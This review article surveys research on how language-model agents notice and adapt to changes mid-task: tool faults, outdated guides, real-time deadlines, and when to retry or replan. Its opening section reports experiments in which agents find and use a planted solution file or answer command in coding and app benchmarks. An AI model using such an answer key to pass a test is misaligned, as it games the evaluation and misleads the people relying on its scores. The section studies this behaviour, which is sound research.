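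### Leaving the answer in plain sight

Engländer and colleagues placed a complete solution in the environment, where the agent had no reason to expect one, and recorded whether the agent saw it and whether it then acted on it. In two sets of programming and command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email and calendars, it was an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

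The table gives the share of all runs in which each agent saw the solution, then the share in which the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to the solution in a command. The version of Command A in the table had extra training on command-line tasks.

| Test | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.7 | Command A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% saw, 37% used | 79% saw, 50% used | 80% saw, 50% used |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% saw, 17% used | 53% saw, 6% used | 94% saw, 15% used |
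| AppWorld | 98% saw, 0.5% used | 100% saw, 0.3% used | 91% saw, 6% used |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. That is clearly true of SWE-Bench and AppWorld. On Terminal-Bench, it depends on whether all runs are counted, because agents never came across the solution file in about a fifth of them. When they did find it, GPT-OSS-120B used it 46% of the time and the other two models about 63%. These figures come from a favourable setting, since the instructions told agents to investigate every file they discovered. With a plainer prompt, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in only 23% of all runs.

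### Blindness or reluctance to cheat

An agent that sees a solution and doesn't use it may be behaving well. When asked for working code, it might think that copying a file called solution.sh would be cheating, or that the file is a trap. Engländer and colleagues tested this by having GLM-4.7 read what such agents wrote in the three turns after they saw the solution.

GLM-4.7 classified none of these runs as an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion. An explicit preference for working independently was rare, at 4.9% or less. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the file in half of its cases, and in another 45% it mentioned the file but did not plan to look at it. On SWE-Bench, both models that Engländer and colleagues analysed failed to mention the file in more than 96% of cases. They checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct.

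File names made little difference either. When the Terminal-Bench solution was in a file called README.md, GPT-OSS-120B used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as when the file was called solution.sh. If the model had been avoiding files that looked like answer keys, it should have used README.md more often.

The agents could use the solution when directed to it. When instructed to find and run the file, GPT-OSS-120B used it in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. This result is less informative about motive, because an instruction to use the file also gives permission. A milder intervention, asking the agent just after it had seen the file whether anything it had observed might be relevant, raised use from 37% to 53%.

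The evidence favours inattention, especially on SWE-Bench, but it doesn't rule out unstated reluctance. Developers train models not to exploit flaws in tests, and this training could lead a model to leave an answer file unused without saying why. The runs in which GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the file and moved on are consistent with either explanation.

Ignoring a planted answer is also a different failure from ignoring a broken tool. The answer file doesn't make any of the plan's assumptions false, so an agent with a workable plan can ignore it and still succeed. In the AGNI tasks, an agent that keeps to its old plan usually fails. The planted answers are therefore better evidence of how agents treat unexpected information than of how they respond when a plan stops working.

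### Why agents stay with the old plan

Hui and colleagues suggest that models become too committed to their initial reasoning and make too little use of new observations. The repeated nohup commands look like an example of this. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test in which agents must discover what disguised tools do, reports a similar pattern, which it calls "belief inertia". The agents correctly learn what the tools do, but when the tools' functions change, they tend to keep relying on what they learned before or search through every possibility again.

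Suppose tools A, B and C have rotated jobs. Once an agent discovers that A now does B's old job, it can work out most of the rest from what it knew about the tools before. An agent that starts from scratch instead has discarded its old beliefs, so excessive commitment to them can't fully explain how agents respond to a change.

Engländer and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing runs in which GPT-OSS-120B either kept or discarded its earlier reasoning between turns. If old reasoning kept the agent on its original course, discarding it should have helped the agent notice the planted solution. Use of the solution rose only from 35.8% to 40.4%, and task success hardly changed.

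A second possible cause is the agents' habits in using tools. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues gave agents a dedicated file editor in addition to the ordinary command line. The agents still saw the solution in at least 88% of runs, but were less likely to use it. With one of the two agent programs tested, GPT-OSS-120B's use of the solution fell from 17% to 11% of runs. The editor had the same effect on a version of Command A that had never used the editor in its extra training. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the model's original training, and that an agent with an editor starts editing without first looking around.

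That habit isn't necessarily bad. The editor raised success rates in every configuration, on ordinary SWE-Bench tasks as well as those with a planted solution. This complicates Engländer and colleagues' claim that the settings that make agents most curious also produce the best performance, although the claim holds for their prompts. Telling GPT-OSS-120B to investigate all files led to the highest use of the planted solution and raised its success on ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%. But investigation can also lower performance. When Engländer and colleagues encrypted the answer and left a hint about how to decrypt it, the success rate was 37.9%, lower than with no planted answer, perhaps because the agent put too much effort into decrypting it.

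A third possible reason agents fail to use a planted solution is narrow training. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often in a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained version solved slightly more, which suggests it tried a wider variety of approaches.

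The Terminal-Bench results support this explanation less than they first appear to. The narrowly trained version used the solution in 41% of runs and the broadly trained one in 50%, but the narrowly trained version also came across it less often. In runs where they saw it, both versions used it about 63% of the time. Narrow training seems to have made the agent look around less, without changing how often it used the solution once it found it. On SWE-Bench, training on similar programming tasks increased use of the solution from 15% to 21%, though this compares only one training run of each version.

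Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, give a more fundamental explanation, which is that the weights of an agent's language model stay fixed while it works. New observations, such as an unexpected error, enter the context but do not change the function that predicts the next word from it. The agent therefore gathers information without improving a model of how its environment works. The researchers argue that a curious agent would need to predict how the environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions during the task, choose actions partly for what it would learn from them, and retain what it learns after the context is gone.

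One objection is that a language model can learn from its context without changing its weights. After reading three examples of an unfamiliar pattern, a model often continues it correctly, and some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian updating. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements. They say it doesn't satisfy the others, because the agent still isn't choosing actions to improve its predictions, and because what it learned is lost when the context ends.

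The AGNI results count against the strongest version of their argument. All seven models had fixed weights, but GPT-5.5 still revised its strategy successfully in more than three quarters of runs. Adding a description of the change to the context also recovered most of the lost performance, so the models could use the information when they were given it. The last two requirements may explain more. An agent that doesn't choose actions for what they reveal has no particular reason to inspect a configuration file when a command fails. That may also be why agents explored poorly in *AdaExploreBench*, even though its settings were simplified.

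Newer models may behave differently. The most recent model in the AGNI, STT-Arena and planted-answer tests is a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash dated 31 July 2026. It had the smallest adaptation gap on two of AGNI's three sets, but one model doesn't establish a trend.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that could help separate these explanations. The agent predicts the result of each action before taking it, and the predictions are scored. In the nohup example, if the agent expects the same command to work after several refusals, it hasn't updated its picture of the environment to match the evidence. If it expects another refusal but runs the command anyway, the fault is in how it chooses actions.

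## Changes that produce no error message

The fake nohup command in Singh and colleagues' tests failed to run, which gave the agent something to explain. A silent change, by contrast, is a mid-task shift or fault that produces no error message, only output that looks normal. Suppose the city's traffic feed crashes at nine in the morning and keeps returning its last report, "bridge open", for the rest of the day, so the delivery robot gets a normal reply to every query.

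Old instructions can also mislead the robot without producing an error, for instance if a street has become one-way since its route guide was written. Even if the feed is accurate when the robot checks it, the bridge may close two minutes later.

### Wrong data in the right format

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares silent faults with visible ones using a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, for jobs such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and emailing the result. The tasks fall into four equal groups. In the first, the tools form a single chain with no substitutes. In the second, a different tool or a short sequence of tools can replace one step. In the third, part of the job has whole alternative sequences. The fourth combines several of these choices in longer tasks.

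Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault:

| | Transient (first call only) | Permanent (every call) |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | an error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | an error such as "Tool Not Found" |
| **Implicit** | wrong data once, then correct data | wrong data every time |

Every model gets the same faulty response in the same case. If several tools can do a step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

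To separate recovery from general competence, Zhu and colleagues count only the runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = runs in which the agent recovered / runs in which it met the fault

An agent counts as recovering if it retries successfully, finds another valid route or stops when the task is impossible. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, nine models recovered on average from 81% of explicit transient faults, 38% of explicit permanent ones, 28% of implicit transient ones and 18% of implicit permanent ones.

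The next table gives the share of tasks that five of the models completed. The arrows show the effect of adding the warning.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 75.5% | 27% → 39.5% | 5.75% → 27.75% | 6% → 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% → 65.25% | 30% → 42.5% | 6.75% → 43.25% | 9% → 34% |
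| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75% | 68% → 71.25% | 34.75% → 46.75% | 12% → 25.5% | 9.75% → 19.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60% → 66.25% | 32.5% → 37% | 8% → 14.75% | 8.5% → 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% → 44.25% | 22.75% → 25.25% | 9.5% → 9.25% | 7.25% → 9% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks with an explicit transient fault and 5.75% with an implicit one. A single retry would have fixed either fault, but only the explicit one came with an error message.

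The warning added no tools or data, yet it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with implicit transient faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. Gemini must already have been able to detect many of the corrupted results, so much of its failure without the warning came from not checking for them.

That explanation fits some models better than others, because the warning did more than raise suspicion. It also listed things to check, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and mentioned that other combinations of tools might work. The results with explicit faults help separate these effects, since an agent can notice an error message without being suspicious. Gemini gained 36.5 points with implicit transient faults but only 5.5 with explicit ones, so suspicion probably explains most of its improvement. Claude gained 22 points with the implicit faults and 26.5 with the explicit ones, and it may just have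 become more willing to retry. MiniMax-M2.7 gained nothing with implicit transient faults.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. This is limited evidence for a trend, since there are only six models, from four developers, and they differ in much besides size.

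### Could the agents have caught the errors?

An agent can fairly be criticized for not suspecting corrupted data only if the data contained enough evidence of the error. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the corrupted data and instructed it to make the error detectable by common sense or basic logic, without any outside check. The instruction's examples include a price of −$50, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, and a total of ten items above a list of two.

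An instruction to a model doesn't guarantee that every output meets the standard. The same prompt asked for errors that were obvious but realistic. It suggested −50°C as an impossible temperature for a city, although Yakutsk sometimes gets that cold.

With the warning, Gemini completed 65.25% of tasks with explicit transient faults and 43.25% with implicit ones. This suggests that the evidence was good enough in roughly two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise complete. For the other third, the scores don't show whether the evidence was too weak or Gemini missed it.

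Both prompts also included an instruction never to replace a tool's result with the model's own knowledge. This rule sensibly guards against invented data, but some of the corrupted results contradicted common knowledge, such as one that gave Beijing's currency as the yen. An agent that followed the rule strictly might have accepted such errors.

Real faults can be much harder to catch. If a price tool switches from dollars to cents, a $40 book appears to cost $4,000, which is obviously wrong. But if the tool returns yesterday's exchange rate, the number looks plausible, and an agent could detect the error only from a timestamp, a second source or its own records. ToolMaze deliberately leaves out errors that look plausible, so its scores measure how well agents notice obviously wrong results.

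A suspicious agent might also reject good data when nothing is wrong. In ToolMaze's published results for tasks without faults, the scores listed with the warning are on average half a point lower than those listed without it. However, Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in the fault conditions, so both sets of scores may come from the ordinary prompt. Research on misleading instructions provides better evidence on this risk.

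### Instructions that have gone out of date

*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a benchmark that gives agents a clear goal and a guide that may be flawed, though every task can still be solved. Some guides leave out steps, some contain false details and some are vague. Others were correct until the environment changed, which Fu and colleagues call misalignment. For example, a road on the route may be closed for construction, or a thief may have taken crops the agent needs.

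The benchmark includes simulated worlds for finding a route through a village, cooking a dish and fighting through a dungeon. Here are the success rates for three models in two of those worlds, from 100 tasks per condition.

| Task and model | Correct guide | Misaligned guide | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 65% | 30% |
| Navigation, GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 24% | 32% |
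| Navigation, Qwen3-235B | 58% | 31% | 32% |
| Dungeon, GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 42% | 16% |
| Dungeon, GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 15% | 10% |
| Dungeon, Qwen3-235B | 69% | 42% | 8% |

A misaligned guide was usually better than none, because much of it was still true. But in navigation, two of these models did at least as well without a guide. Letting GPT-4.1-mini try a task up to three times and write down what went wrong after each failure raised its success with misaligned navigation guides only from 65% to 67%.

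In one example, the guide was written in summer and tells the agent to turn left at some green firs and red bushes. In winter, the agent sees snow-covered firs and bushes in the right place, decides that they don't match, and walks on. In another, the agent needs corn, which the guide lists as growing on the farm. The corn there isn't ripe, but the shop has some in stock. The agent notices both facts but refuses to buy the corn because it trusts the guide, which names the farm, over its own observations.

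MIRAGE also has 450 tasks on simulated websites, on which Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4o. On the site modelled on Reddit, it completed 87% of tasks with a correct guide, 56% when the guide no longer matched the interface, and 11% with no guide. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how well current ones would do.

In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues measured the downside of making agents suspicious. They told some agents that the guide might be flawed, described the likely flaw and showed an example of recovery.

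| Task and guide | Success without warning | Success with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, correct distances | 90% | 90% |
| Navigation, wrong distances | 22% | 16% |
| Navigation, road closed for construction | 8% | 6% |
| Navigation, correct landmarks | 46% | 43% |
| Navigation, landmarks from another season | 33% | 30% |
| Cooking, correct guide | 65% | 58% |
| Cooking, stored ingredients missing | 48% | 60% |

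In cooking, the warning added 12 points when ingredients were missing and subtracted 7 points when the guide was correct, because agents began to doubt accurate instructions. By those figures, a warning helps overall only if the guide is wrong more than 37% of the time (7 / (12 + 7)). In navigation, the warning didn't help. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The contrast with ToolMaze probably comes from where the agent can find evidence of an error. A negative price is suspicious as soon as the agent reads it, but "walk seven tiles north" looks the same whether seven is right or wrong. The agent has to compare the instruction with its surroundings and then find the correct distance itself. A general warning doesn't help much with either step. A more useful instruction would name something to check, such as the landmark that should be visible after seven tiles.

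### The world moves while the model thinks

Most benchmarks for language-model agents pause the environment while the model writes its next step. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that keeps the environment running. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and taxis. According to *ARE* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, time flows continuously in every scenario, so if a model takes four minutes to decide, four minutes pass on the phone.

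News of an event waits in a queue until the model's next turn. If a friend cancels a meeting while the model is writing a command to book a taxi, the agent sends the command before it reads about the cancellation.

One set of scenarios has strict timing. For example, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering the taxi, then order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 scored 0% on this set with high reasoning effort, 2.3% with low effort and 5.2% with minimal effort. On ordinary tasks that required a long series of actions, it scored 69.2% with high effort, 52.7% with low effort and 31.9% with minimal effort. More thinking improved the agent's choices, but in the timed scenarios it made them too late.

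Froger and colleagues then repeated the timed scenarios without counting the model's thinking time. GPT-5's score with high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Delay was therefore a large part of the problem, but these models still failed about two thirds or more of the scenarios. Some scenarios required several actions at nearly the same moment, which the test program couldn't fully support. The scores also don't separate lateness from outdated information, since an agent can miss a deadline even if all its information is current.

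The Real-Time Reasoning Gym shows the effect of outdated information more directly. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as a set of three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances after the model has generated a set number of tokens (word fragments), whether or not the model has chosen a move. If it hasn't, the game uses a default move, such as continuing in the same direction.

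An agent that planned several moves at a time scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per game step, but 0.05 with 4,000. In one run of a snake game, the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned about its earlier position. The agent then carried out a plan that was sound for that earlier position and steered the snake into a wall. This is the same kind of error as Hui and colleagues' stale-state execution.

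Limiting the model's thinking fixes the delay but leads to worse decisions. An agent that had to choose a move at every step scored 0.89 on easy games and 0.15 on hard ones. Wen and colleagues therefore combined quick moves with longer planning in a system called AgileThinker. One model keeps planning, while a second picks each move from the latest observation and whatever the planner has written so far. AgileThinker scored 0.90 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.58 with 4,000.

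AgileThinker kept its advantage in a test with a real clock, scoring 0.88 in the road game, compared with 0.24 for the fast agent and 0.12 for the planner. But the game advanced only once every six minutes, which may suit an agent watching ticket sales but is far too slow for a robot in traffic.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use one model and insert each new observation into its reasoning as it arrives, to prevent an error they call the "stale state problem". In the snake game, inserting observations this way raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 when the model had 200 tokens per step, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 when it had 50. Fresh information evidently helps only if the model has time to use it. They tested one small model in two simple games, so larger agents may respond differently.

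### Looking again before an irreversible step

Besides thinking, an agent may do other work between checking a condition and relying on it. For example, it may check a hotel's price, spend ten minutes comparing flights, and then book the room. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Some agents don't check at all. *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark with over 300 tools, reports that agents often assume their environment is in a clean default state. The best system completed about 55% of the benchmark's tasks, while people completed more than 90%.

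A simple model shows how the risk grows. Suppose a condition fails at a constant average rate of λ per minute. If it held when the agent checked it, the chance that it has failed τ minutes later is:

P = 1 − e^(−λτ)

If the last room at a hotel sells after 50 minutes on average, λ is 0.02 per minute. An agent that checks availability, thinks for ten minutes and then books has an 18% chance of finding the room gone. If it checks again five seconds before booking, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

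To catch these changes, an agent can check the environment again just before any step it can't undo, such as paying, deleting a file or driving onto a bridge. It needs to recheck only the conditions that the rest of the plan depends on, which goal regression can identify when the actions are formally described. If a step is easy to reverse, the agent can often act first and correct any mistake later.

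The second check has to be quick. If the agent looks again and then deliberates for another ten minutes, the gap between looking and acting is as long as before. It should settle on a simple test beforehand, such as "book if the room is still free and costs less than £120". If the test fails, the agent goes back to planning. AgileThinker divides the work in a similar way.

Checking again just before booking a hotel room shortens the gap between the check and the booking but can't remove it, because somebody else may take the room in the last five seconds. Some systems let an agent combine the check and the action in one request. For example, an agent can tell a database to update a record only if nobody has changed it since the agent read it. A booking site may instead hold a room for fifteen minutes while the customer decides. Physical actions may have no such safeguard, so a robot has to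 keep watching the barrier while it crosses a lifting bridge.

Checking again doesn't help either if the source is wrong. The crashed traffic feed will keep returning "bridge open" no matter how often the robot queries it. The robot needs to check when the report was written, or look at the bridge with its own camera.

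## Deciding whether to continue, investigate or replan

Suppose the delivery robot has just loaded the parcel at the depot when another robot reports that the bridge may be closed. Such reports have often been wrong, so the robot puts the chance of a closure at 30%. It can carry on towards the bridge, switch to the tunnel, or spend a minute reading the city's traffic feed. As in the earlier example, taking the tunnel from the depot adds 15 minutes to the trip, while driving to the bridge first and finding it closed adds 40.

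Leaving the feed aside for now, the robot should replan if

p · L > C

Here p is the probability that the plan is broken, L is the loss from continuing with a broken plan, and C is the loss from replanning, including any extra length of the new route. For the robot, L is 40 minutes and C is 15, so it should take the tunnel once p exceeds 15/40, or 37.5%. At 30%, it should still take the bridge, because continuing loses 12 minutes on average, less than the 15 it always loses by taking the tunnel.

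The answer depends on the stakes as much as on the evidence. If the parcel holds a blood sample that would spoil during a 40-minute delay, L includes the value of the sample, and the robot should take the tunnel at a much lower probability. Designers can use the same comparison to decide how sensitive a change detector should be. (An agent can also stop altogether, an option that a later section covers.)

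### When to investigate first

If the traffic feed is accurate, the robot can read it and take the tunnel only when the bridge is closed. It then loses an average of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 minutes, plus one minute to read the feed. The total of 5.5 minutes is less than half the loss from either of the other options.

The value of information is the amount by which knowing the answer reduces the expected loss, before subtracting the cost of finding out. For a source that is always right, it is:

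value = min(pL, C) − pC

At 30%, this comes to 7.5 minutes. The value peaks at 9.4 minutes when p is 37.5%, where the robot has no preference between the routes, and falls towards zero as the robot becomes more certain either way about the closure. Reading the feed is worth a minute if the chance of a closure is between 4% and 93%. Above that range, the robot should take the tunnel without reading the feed, because the feed is unlikely to change its choice.

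An agent gains nothing from information that can't change its decision. For example, a robot has no reason to read its traffic feed if it knows the feed has crashed.

Waiting for good information can also do more harm than acting on poor information. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give the example of MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not reach a decision before then, but a doctor often has to choose a treatment sooner, based on the first signs of bacterial growth.

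### How many times to retry

When a tool fails, a retry is both a second attempt and a cheap test of whether the tool still works. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a tool is permanently broken, in which case it always fails. If it isn't broken, it still fails 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is broken after n failures in a row is:

P(broken) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1ⁿ)

Suppose also that a retry takes one step, and that an alternative route takes four steps and always works. The agent can switch now, or retry once more and switch only if the retry fails.

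| Failures so far | Chance that the tool is broken | Chance that a retry works | Expected cost of one more retry | Cost of switching now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 59% | 2.6 steps | 4 steps |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 4.4 steps | 4 steps |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 4.9 steps | 4 steps |

The agent should therefore retry once and then switch. It only needs to consider one retry at a time. Each failure makes the next success less likely, so if one more retry isn't worthwhile, several more aren't either.

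In general, a retry is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than the work it takes divided by the work the alternative takes. With these failure rates, the first retry is worthwhile if the alternative takes more than 1.7 times as much work as a retry. The threshold rises to about 7 times for a second retry and about 60 times for a third. An agent whose only alternative is to redo 100 steps should retry three times before giving up on the tool.

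The right number of retries also depends on what the agent knew beforehand. If only 1% of such tools were permanently broken, the agent should retry twice, given the original costs. The wording of the error matters too. If "Tool Not Found" is 20 times as common with permanent faults as with temporary ones, one such message raises the chance that the tool is permanently broken from 34% to 91%, and the agent should switch at once.

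These calculations assume that a working tool's failures are independent, but real outages tend to last a while. If a working tool that has just failed has a 70% chance of failing again, an instant retry works only 20% of the time, and switching is better. Waiting may be better still. If one step of waiting brings the failure rate back down to 10%, waiting, retrying once and switching if necessary takes 3.6 steps on average.

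It can therefore be reasonable to repeat a failed command once, as Grok-4.20 often did in the terminal tasks of Singh and colleagues, but repeating it a third or fourth time is hard to justify unless every alternative would take a lot of time or resources.

### Why agents shouldn't replan at every step

Replanning uses computation and takes time, during which the world may change again. The planner on Deep Space 1, for example, needed 50 to 90 minutes for each new plan. Without these drawbacks, an agent could replan before every action and never follow an outdated plan.

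Replanning can also waste work that is already done. A robot that has driven 25 minutes of a 30-minute route has only five minutes left, so a 20-minute alternative that would have been better at the start is now worse. The robot's progress so far is useful only on the old route. A planner accounts for this if it compares the time remaining on each route, but not if it compares their total times.

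Frequent replanning can also make an agent oscillate between plans. Suppose the robot is equally far from the bridge and the tunnel, and its traffic estimates fluctuate by a couple of minutes. If it always heads for whichever route looks faster, it may keep turning round and reach neither. One remedy is to switch only when the expected saving exceeds a margin, such as five minutes. The robot will then miss some small savings, but the fluctuations will no longer keep it from crossing the river.

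### Bratman's case for commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential argument for sticking to plans in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He starts from people's limited time for thinking and their need to coordinate with one another. Someone who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train can stop comparing it with the bus and ask a friend to meet her at the station. If she reopened the question every few minutes, she would save no time, and her friend couldn't rely on her. People should therefore usually avoid reconsidering their intentions, though she should think again if she hears of a train strike.

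People usually keep to a plan without deciding to, because habit determines what makes them reconsider. Bratman argues that we should judge these habits by their results, rather than judge each case separately. On this view, someone with good habits may be rational to keep to her plan even when reconsidering would have turned out better.

This invites an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule-based versions of utilitarianism. He accused them of "rule-worship" because they tell people to follow a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. Bratman tries to avoid the problem by limiting his argument to cases where the person doesn't deliberate about whether to reconsider. A traveller who has already reopened the question and found that the bus is better can't defend taking the train by pointing to her good habits.

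An engineer has to supply the habits for an artificial agent. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design in which the agent's existing plans filter out incompatible options before the agent spends time on them. A second component, the filter override, lets the agent consider some of those options anyway. The theory doesn't specify how sensitive the override should be, so researchers ran experiments to find out.

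### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid, while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and vanish. Pollack and Ringuette made both the robot and the world adjustable because they expected the best way of controlling deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

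David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simpler version of the Tileworld. They called an agent bold if it finished each plan before reconsidering, and cautious if it reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed fast, because they noticed sooner when a hole disappeared or a better one opened.

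An engineer who knows how fast the environment changes could choose the level of commitment in advance. Otherwise the agent needs a way to set its own. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), provide the theory for this. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, such as deciding whether a problem deserves more thought. Russell and Wefald treat thinking as one more action the agent can take. The agent always has a default action ready, and the value of a computation d is:

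V(d) = E[ U(a_d) − U(a₀) ] − T(d)

Here a₀ is the default action, a_d is the action the agent would choose after the computation, U measures how good each action's result is, and T(d) is the penalty for the time spent. The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, then acts.

Suppose the robot will take the bridge by default, and a two-minute search of the map has a 20% chance of finding a route that is 15 minutes faster. The search saves three minutes on average and takes two, so it is worth doing. If the search took four minutes, the robot should just drive. Like information, a computation has no benefit if it can't change the action.

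Calculating these values exactly could take longer than the planning it is meant to control. Russell and Wefald therefore look only one computation ahead, valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. As a result, a search that needs three stages to find anything may seem worthless at the first stage. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman developed a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, and applied it to medical decisions in which a system must limit how long it reasons before acting.

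### An agent that sets its own commitment

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, used Russell and Wefald's theory to build an adaptive agent for a Tileworld in which the agent scores by reaching holes. The agent reconsiders when

distance to its chosen hole ≥ average distance to a location / expected number of new holes

The expected number is how many holes have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and the chosen hole is 6 steps away. If one new hole has probably appeared, the right-hand side is 10 and the agent keeps going. If two have probably appeared, it is 5 and the agent looks for a closer hole.

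Schut and Wooldridge compared this agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and varied how fast the world changed, on a scale from 1 to 80. Making a plan took zero, one, two or four steps.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective of the three at every rate of change. The bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and worse above that. The cautious agent's weaker results at the lower rates are odd, because planning used none of its time. It may have abandoned too many journeys for holes that had just appeared nearby.

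When planning took four steps, the cautious agent did worst because it spent four steps planning after every move. The adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves. Whether that makes it better depends on how important it is to limit moves, which is very important for a robot running on a battery.

The replanning inequality implies that an agent should replan less often when planning takes longer, but Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent reconsidered sooner. They explain that more can change while the agent is planning. However, their rule for the Tileworld has no term for planning time, so the agent couldn't weigh that time against the benefit of replanning, as Russell and Wefald's formula requires. That omission may also be why the adaptive agent scored no better than the bold agent when planning took a long time.

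Schut and Wooldridge also gave the agent fixed statistics on how fast its world changed, and left learning them to future work. A delivery company might have such figures for bridge closures, but an agent using an unfamiliar website would not.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues against treating reconsideration as a kind of metareasoning. Building on Bratman's theory, he proposes that agents compare individual "determinants" of their preferences instead of the overall desirability of each option. For example, the robot might reconsider on hearing that the tunnel has become faster, without first working out how the tunnel would affect its battery and later deliveries. An agent that had to calculate the full value of every alternative before reconsidering would already have done most of the computation that reconsidering requires. But a single factor can be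 misleading, and a robot that reacts to every faster route will often reconsider unnecessarily.

### Teaching a language model when to plan

Many language-model agents behave like cautious agents. ReAct, a common method, prompts the model to reason in writing before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) tested whether planning less often would work better.

They describe the decision much as Russell and Wefald do. They weigh a new plan's expected improvement in future reward over the old plan against the tokens the model writes, the time it takes, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. The agent never calculates these quantities. In the main tests, taking longer also carried no penalty, because the environments paused while the model wrote.

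Without further training, a Llama-3.3-70B model did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. This was true both in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures, and in a maze-like graph where the agent had to find a target but could see only nearby points.

The graph task gave some evidence of oscillation. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most often, and the agent that never planned also did it often. Moderate planning made the agent's movements more consistent.

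The best planning frequency depended on the model, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the graph task the more it planned, possibly because the task was easy enough without a plan. In Crafter, its results also fell sharply when it planned at every step, but part of the drop came from a formatting problem rather than from changing plans. The model confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning.

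Asking a model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work reliably, since models tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. First it imitated 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model, which had planned at fixed intervals of between 2 and 12 steps. Then it practised by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. These are the results in Crafter:

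| Model and training | When it planned | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation only | When it chose | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | When it chose | 0.210 | 10,819 |
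| 8B, both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both | When it chose | 0.387 | 1,714 |

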